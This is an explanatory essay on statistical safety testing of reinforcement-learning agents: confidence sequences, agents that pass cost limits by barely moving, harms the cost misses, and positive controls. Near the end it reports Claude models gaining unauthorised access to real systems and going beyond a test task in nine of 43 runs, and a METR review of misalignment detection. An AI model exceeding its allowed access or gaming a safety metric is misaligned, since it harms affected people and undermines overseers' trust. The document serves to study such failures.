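Bongers (2026), in the magazine *ERCIM News*, describes confidence sequences for evaluating an untried policy from data recorded under another policy. In the article's example, a player has records of a friend's daily games and wants to know whether a different strategy would do better. If the player waits for more games and compares again whenever the confidence intervals for the two strategies overlap, the sample size depends on the results, and ordinary intervals are no longer valid. In a simulation of a simple grid game, ordinary intervals missed the true value at several sample sizes, while the chance that the confidence sequence had ever missed it stayed within the intended error rate.

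This kind of evaluation becomes much harder as episodes get longer, because two policies that differ slightly at every step soon have few courses of events in common. The bound in SPoRt grows so quickly for a similar reason. Bongers's sequences are also asymptotic, so they are only approximately valid and need large samples. *AnyRank* (2026), a method for ranking robot policies, avoids such approximations because tests on real robots are often too small for them to be reliable. The exact methods in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* instead assume that every outcome lies in a known range, which can make the intervals very wide for the hazard-zone robot, as with Hoeffding's inequality.

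Monitoring several tasks also raises the earlier problem of multiple tests. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) notes that separate confidence sequences for each group of data must share the allowed error rate. If the claim concerns a fixed mixture of tasks, a single sequence is enough. The researcher weights each episode by its task's share of the mixture divided by the probability of choosing that task for testing. If a robot will spend 10% of its time in a warehouse yard but half of its test episodes take place there, each yard episode gets a weight of 0.2. The resulting average doesn't support a claim about the yard alone.

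Confidence sequences are most useful for test episodes of a single policy, which are numerous and arrive one at a time. They are much less useful for training runs, because with only 20 or 30 runs an asymptotic sequence is unreliable and an exact one is usually too wide to support a conclusion. A researcher making a claim about a training method is generally better off fixing the number of runs in advance, or planning one or two early checks with stricter limits.

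## What can a passed test still miss?

The precautions described so far limit how often an unsafe agent passes by luck. They assume that the recorded cost captures the harm, that the test resembles the agent's later use and that nobody changes the agent afterwards. If one of these assumptions is false, a larger sample only makes a misleading answer more precise. Tetteh and Fleming's driving study, which earlier illustrated the danger of pooling episodes, is a good example because they closely examined the reasons for their best result.

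### Fewer severe violations in heavy traffic

The study combines PPO-Lagrangian with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a written description. During training, CLIP compares pictures of the road with descriptions of good driving, such as a car staying centred in its lane, and the agent earns a small bonus for a good match. Descriptions of danger also feed into the penalty on cost, but Tetteh and Fleming found that this had almost no effect.

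They tested the method in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, in three settings with progressively denser traffic and larger maps. The table shows the share of episodes with a cost above 100, four times the limit. The last column comes from the second set of runs, which mistakenly used the same configuration as the first.

| Setting | Runs per method | PPO-Lagrangian | With CLIP | 95% interval for the change, in points | With CLIP, second set (5 runs) |
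|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 | 25.2% |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 | 21.2% |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 | 27.6% |

On the hard setting, the rate of severe violations fell by 12.2 points. The bootstrap interval over training runs excludes zero, but such intervals tend to be too narrow. A Welch interval for the same runs, from −22.9 to −1.5, also excludes zero, and the rate fell for nine of the ten seeds. An improvement on these scenarios is therefore likely, but its size is very uncertain. Tetteh and Fleming would have reported a fall of 4 points if they had trained only the second set.

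On the easy setting, the method did worse with all three seeds, and the cause was not identified. A Welch confidence interval for the difference includes zero, so three runs per method are too few to settle whether the method is really worse there.

The new method would pass a relative test on severe violations, even with a margin of zero, but it would clearly fail a strict test on the hard setting. Its mean cost there was 105.1, down from 149.8 but still four times the limit. Even the best of its ten policies exceeded the limit, with a mean cost of 27.1.

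### Low cost from standing still

A car can stay within a safety limit by barely moving. On the hard setting, 28.6% of the new method's episodes had no cost and a reward below 20, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. Tetteh and Fleming suspect that the car did very little in many of these episodes, most of which came from two of the ten policies.

If we leave these episodes out, the rate of severe violations is 27.2% with CLIP and 33.3% without, so the difference shrinks to about half. This comparison is rough, because the car may have stood still in exactly the scenarios where it would otherwise have crashed, and leaving out episodes after the fact can mislead in the same way as leaving out runs. Still, inactivity in two policies can't easily explain why nine policies improved.

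Average reward does not reveal the problem. It rose from −653 to −468 because crashes reduce the reward so much that it mostly measures safety. Across 36 policies, mean reward and mean cost had a correlation of −0.995. A parked car would presumably earn about zero, beating both methods on reward as well as cost. Requiring a minimum distance or share of completed journeys would expose inactivity here, but requiring a minimum reward would not.

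Another example from the study shows that an agent can pass the strict test while failing at its task. In FormulaOne, from Safety Gymnasium, a race car has to follow a walled track through seven stages. On the hardest level, five policies trained with a version of the new method had mean costs of 11.1, 13.8, 25.7, 10.7 and 17.3. Their average is 15.7 and the 95% upper confidence bound is 21.6, below the limit of 25. But none of the five completed a single stage in any of its 50 episodes. The method also did not pass in another evaluation, on 50 different episodes per policy, where the mean cost was 22.1 and the bound was about 34.

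None of the other methods tested for progress on that level completed a stage either. The methods that drove further also had higher costs, with a correlation of 0.98 between mean distance and mean cost, but this pattern comes mainly from the two that drove furthest. The other four covered similar distances, yet their costs differed by a factor of 2.5, so distance alone does not explain which methods crashed.

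Tetteh and Fleming therefore treat low cost with almost no reward as "degenerate behaviour". This criterion works in FormulaOne, where reward measures progress, but only if the bonus from CLIP is excluded. According to the training logs, the five policies earned an average reward of 31.8 with the bonus and 0.06 without it.

Other safe methods have the same weakness. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) compares methods that infer safety rules from examples of good behaviour. On one task, a method called VICRL cut the cost by 88% relative to an agent that ignored safety, while its competitor cut it by 76%. But VICRL's reward was −14.12, and it failed to solve the task.

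An agent may pass a safety test by doing nothing, so a second test should require a minimum task performance, fixed in advance. For a delivery robot, the lower confidence bound on the share of trips completed might have to be above 90%. Running an agent that never moves is a simple way to check whether the second test is needed. If that agent passes the safety test, then a pass on that test alone is little evidence that a useful agent is safe.

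### Harms that cost nothing

A cost of zero on the easiest level of FormulaOne is no evidence that a car avoids collisions, because the track has walls but no barriers, and the simulator assigns no cost for hitting a wall. Every method in the study had zero cost there in every run, including PPO, which doesn't try to avoid costs. On the next level, which adds 200 barriers and assigns a cost for contact with barriers or walls, PPO's average cost was 217.

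A cost can also miss a harm because of how researchers process the data. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) studies agents that learn from hospital records how to adjust insulin. Researchers usually divide such records into equal intervals, often of four hours, and average the readings in each. A dangerously low blood sugar reading and a dangerously high one can then average to a normal value, so an agent could cause both and have no recorded cost.

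To expose omissions like these, researchers need to record more than the cost function uses. In a driving simulator, they could log every contact and near miss, whether or not it carries a cost. An observer who does not know which events carry a cost could also watch a random sample of episodes and note anything harmful. If the observer sees no case of an unlisted harm in 100 episodes of one policy, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on that harm's rate. The investigators in the saxagliptin trial found the rise in heart failure because they recorded more than the main endpoint.

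### Tests that do not resemble use

Tetteh and Fleming accidentally tested their drivers on 50 scenarios from the training pool. They meant to use new scenarios, numbered 10,000 to 10,049, but the pool contained 10,000 scenarios, and the evaluation code divided each number by the size of the pool and used the remainder. Scenario 10,000 became scenario 0, scenario 10,001 became scenario 1, and so on.

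The policies had probably not trained on most of the test scenarios. Training lasted a million steps, or about 1,000 full-length episodes, so if scenarios were drawn at random, each policy would have trained on about one in ten of them. Nobody recorded which ones. More importantly, every test scenario had the same traffic density and map size as in training, so the results don't show how the cars would drive at other densities or on maps of other sizes.

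Details of the test also affected which setting seemed to benefit. In an earlier evaluation, severe violations fell from 41.0% to 26.0% on the medium setting and hardly changed on the hard one. In the final evaluation, the improvement was on the hard setting instead. The earlier evaluation used a smaller pool of scenarios, fewer episodes and random traffic, and kept one simulator running from episode to episode. The policies differed too, so the test conditions may not be the only cause.

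Frost and colleagues measured how misleading a test can be when it shares a flaw with the training data. They used a simulator with 30 virtual diabetes patients, in which the time between treatment decisions varied at random, as it does in a hospital. A trained agent acted as a competent doctor and generated the records. They trained other agents with three algorithms, either on the original records or on versions with regular intervals.

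Agents trained on four-hour averages of the records treated the virtual patients less well than the simulated doctor did, and up to 60% worse than agents trained on the original records. A standard method of predicting performance from past records did not reveal this. It predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the agents achieved when it was applied to the averaged records, but it was reasonably accurate for agents trained with two of the algorithms on the original records.

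The error went unnoticed because the same averaging distorted both the training data and the test data. In real intensive-care records, Frost and colleagues found that when a blood sugar reading and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same interval, the usual processing reversed their apparent order more than 70% of the time. An agent could therefore learn from a false sequence of cause and effect and still score well on a test that contained it.

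The best check is to use conditions that were not used in training. For a robot, this could mean a second simulator, different floor layouts or a supervised trial on the real machine. Researchers should report the cost under familiar and unfamiliar conditions separately, because an average of the two can hide a large increase. Such tests are rare in medicine. Of 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, three tested their agents in a prospective human trial and two in a simulated environment. The other 45 used only past records.

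### Agents that change after the test

A company may keep training an agent that has passed its test, for example because its robots are moving to a new warehouse. This training may not preserve what the agent learned about safety. In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) taught agents to avoid hazards in small grid worlds and then trained them on a related task. Methods that only discourage large changes to the network did not prevent the agents from forgetting how to avoid the original hazards.

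One method first lists the safe actions in every state where some action could cause harm. It then calculates a range for each of the network's weights, such that any combination of weights within these ranges chooses a safe action in all of those states. After each training update, it moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest permitted value.

The resulting guarantee doesn't depend on a sample of test episodes, but it covers only the original task. Someone also has to label the unsafe actions in advance, which is feasible in a grid world but much harder for a robot with a camera. For most agents, the practical check is to repeat the whole safety test on every new version before anyone uses it.

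The owner also needs to confirm that the installed policy is the one that passed. A digital fingerprint of the policy file, recorded with the test result, is enough to check this. One of Tetteh and Fleming's FormulaOne runs trained the agent for 39 rounds but saved only the untrained network. They initially included that network in one evaluation, where its mean cost was 307.9, compared with 27.5 and 15.8 for the two trained policies of the same method. If they had instead tested a safe policy and installed the untrained one in the car, the test result would not have revealed the mistake.

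### Agents that the test must fail

The untrained network was also an accidental check on the test. Laboratories routinely include a positive control, a sample that should give a positive result, so they notice if the equipment has stopped working. A safety test can likewise include an agent known to be unsafe. If that agent passes, a pass by any other agent is not evidence that it is safe.

PPO is a convenient control because most studies train it anyway. On the hardest level of FormulaOne, its mean cost was 342, so the test could detect at least large violations. On the easiest level, its cost was zero, which readers should have taken as a sign that the test could not detect collisions.

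Such an extreme control does not show that the test can detect a moderate excess. A control with a cost only slightly above the limit would be better. With a limit of 25, for example, a researcher could use a Lagrangian method to train control agents to a target of 30. If the method reached that target, the test would almost certainly detect the excess in the 21-run study registered earlier, but with five runs it would detect it only about two times in three.

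A power calculation gives the same figures without extra training, but it assumes that the rest of the test works. Running the control agent also checks whether the simulator records collisions, whether the scenarios contain enough hazards and whether the analysis code is correct. It can't show whether the test detects harms that the control agent doesn't cause. For example, a control agent that speeds doesn't show whether the test can detect tailgating.

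Positive controls address a problem that trial statisticians call assay sensitivity, which also arises for large language models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in an August 2026 risk report that catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those with harmful aims that nobody intended) was unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, an independent evaluation group, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Known incidents can serve as a partial control. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models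 had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, but missed a fourth. A later search of 481 million transcripts found all four and no others as serious. This suggests that the wider search can find similar incidents, but it gives little information about subtler harm.

### Where the comparison with clinical trials breaks down

Researchers can repeat a training run, which makes the trial standard easier to meet. One run of the new driving method on the hard setting took about six hours on a graphics processor, so ten more would have taken two and a half days. Those runs would have helped establish whether the method's rate of severe violations was closer to 19% or 28%. A drug company with an equally unclear result might need years and thousands of new patients. Researchers can also test two policies in identical traffic, while a trial of heart attack treatments has to compare different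 patients.

Because these studies are easy to repeat, a researcher can quietly rerun one until it succeeds, so registration matters at least as much as it does for drugs. A repeat also doesn't always give the same result. Tetteh and Fleming found that rewards differed by as much as 47% in five pairs of identically configured FormulaOne runs. In four of the pairs, one run's cost was at some point more than twice the other's. Rerunning the original seeds to check a published result would not work in FormulaOne.

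The population of seeds is artificial, because seeds are only numbers, whereas patients in a trial represent future patients. This makes seeds easier to sample well. A computer can draw them at random, while a trial depends on volunteers, who may be healthier than other patients. Tetteh and Fleming seem to have picked their seeds by hand, since they include familiar numbers such as 42, 123, 2718 and 3141. This is probably harmless, but a random draw would remove any doubt.

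Testing policies trained from many random seeds measures how an artificial population varies, which matters less to someone who installs a single policy. The owner of one self-driving car needs to know how it will behave in rain, on unfamiliar roads and among impatient drivers, and testing more seeds doesn't show that.

A strict statistical standard is easier to meet in simulation because simulated harm injures no one. Researchers can let an agent crash thousands of times to measure a rare event, and they can build deliberately dangerous agents as controls, which no ethics committee would allow in a trial with patients. The absence of real harm also makes the standard less relevant to early research, where a false pass mainly wastes other researchers' time. The standard becomes important once someone relies on the result outside the simulator.

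Some tests are less isolated than they seem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked a Claude model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. A test like this needs to protect the people it could affect, as clinical trials protect patients, including through rules for stopping early.

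The standard is harder to meet for software than for drugs because software changes faster. A drug's formula can stay the same for decades while evidence about it accumulates, but an agent's developer may release a new version every week, and each one needs its own test. If every version had a true cost exactly at the limit, a strict test with a 5% error rate would have a 93% chance of wrongly passing at least one of the year's 52 versions.

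Weekly testing is easy in a fast simulator, but the real robot that needed 52 hours of test episodes would spend almost a third of every week being tested. The developer could test less often by releasing fewer versions, or use a method that limits how far an update can change the agent's behaviour.
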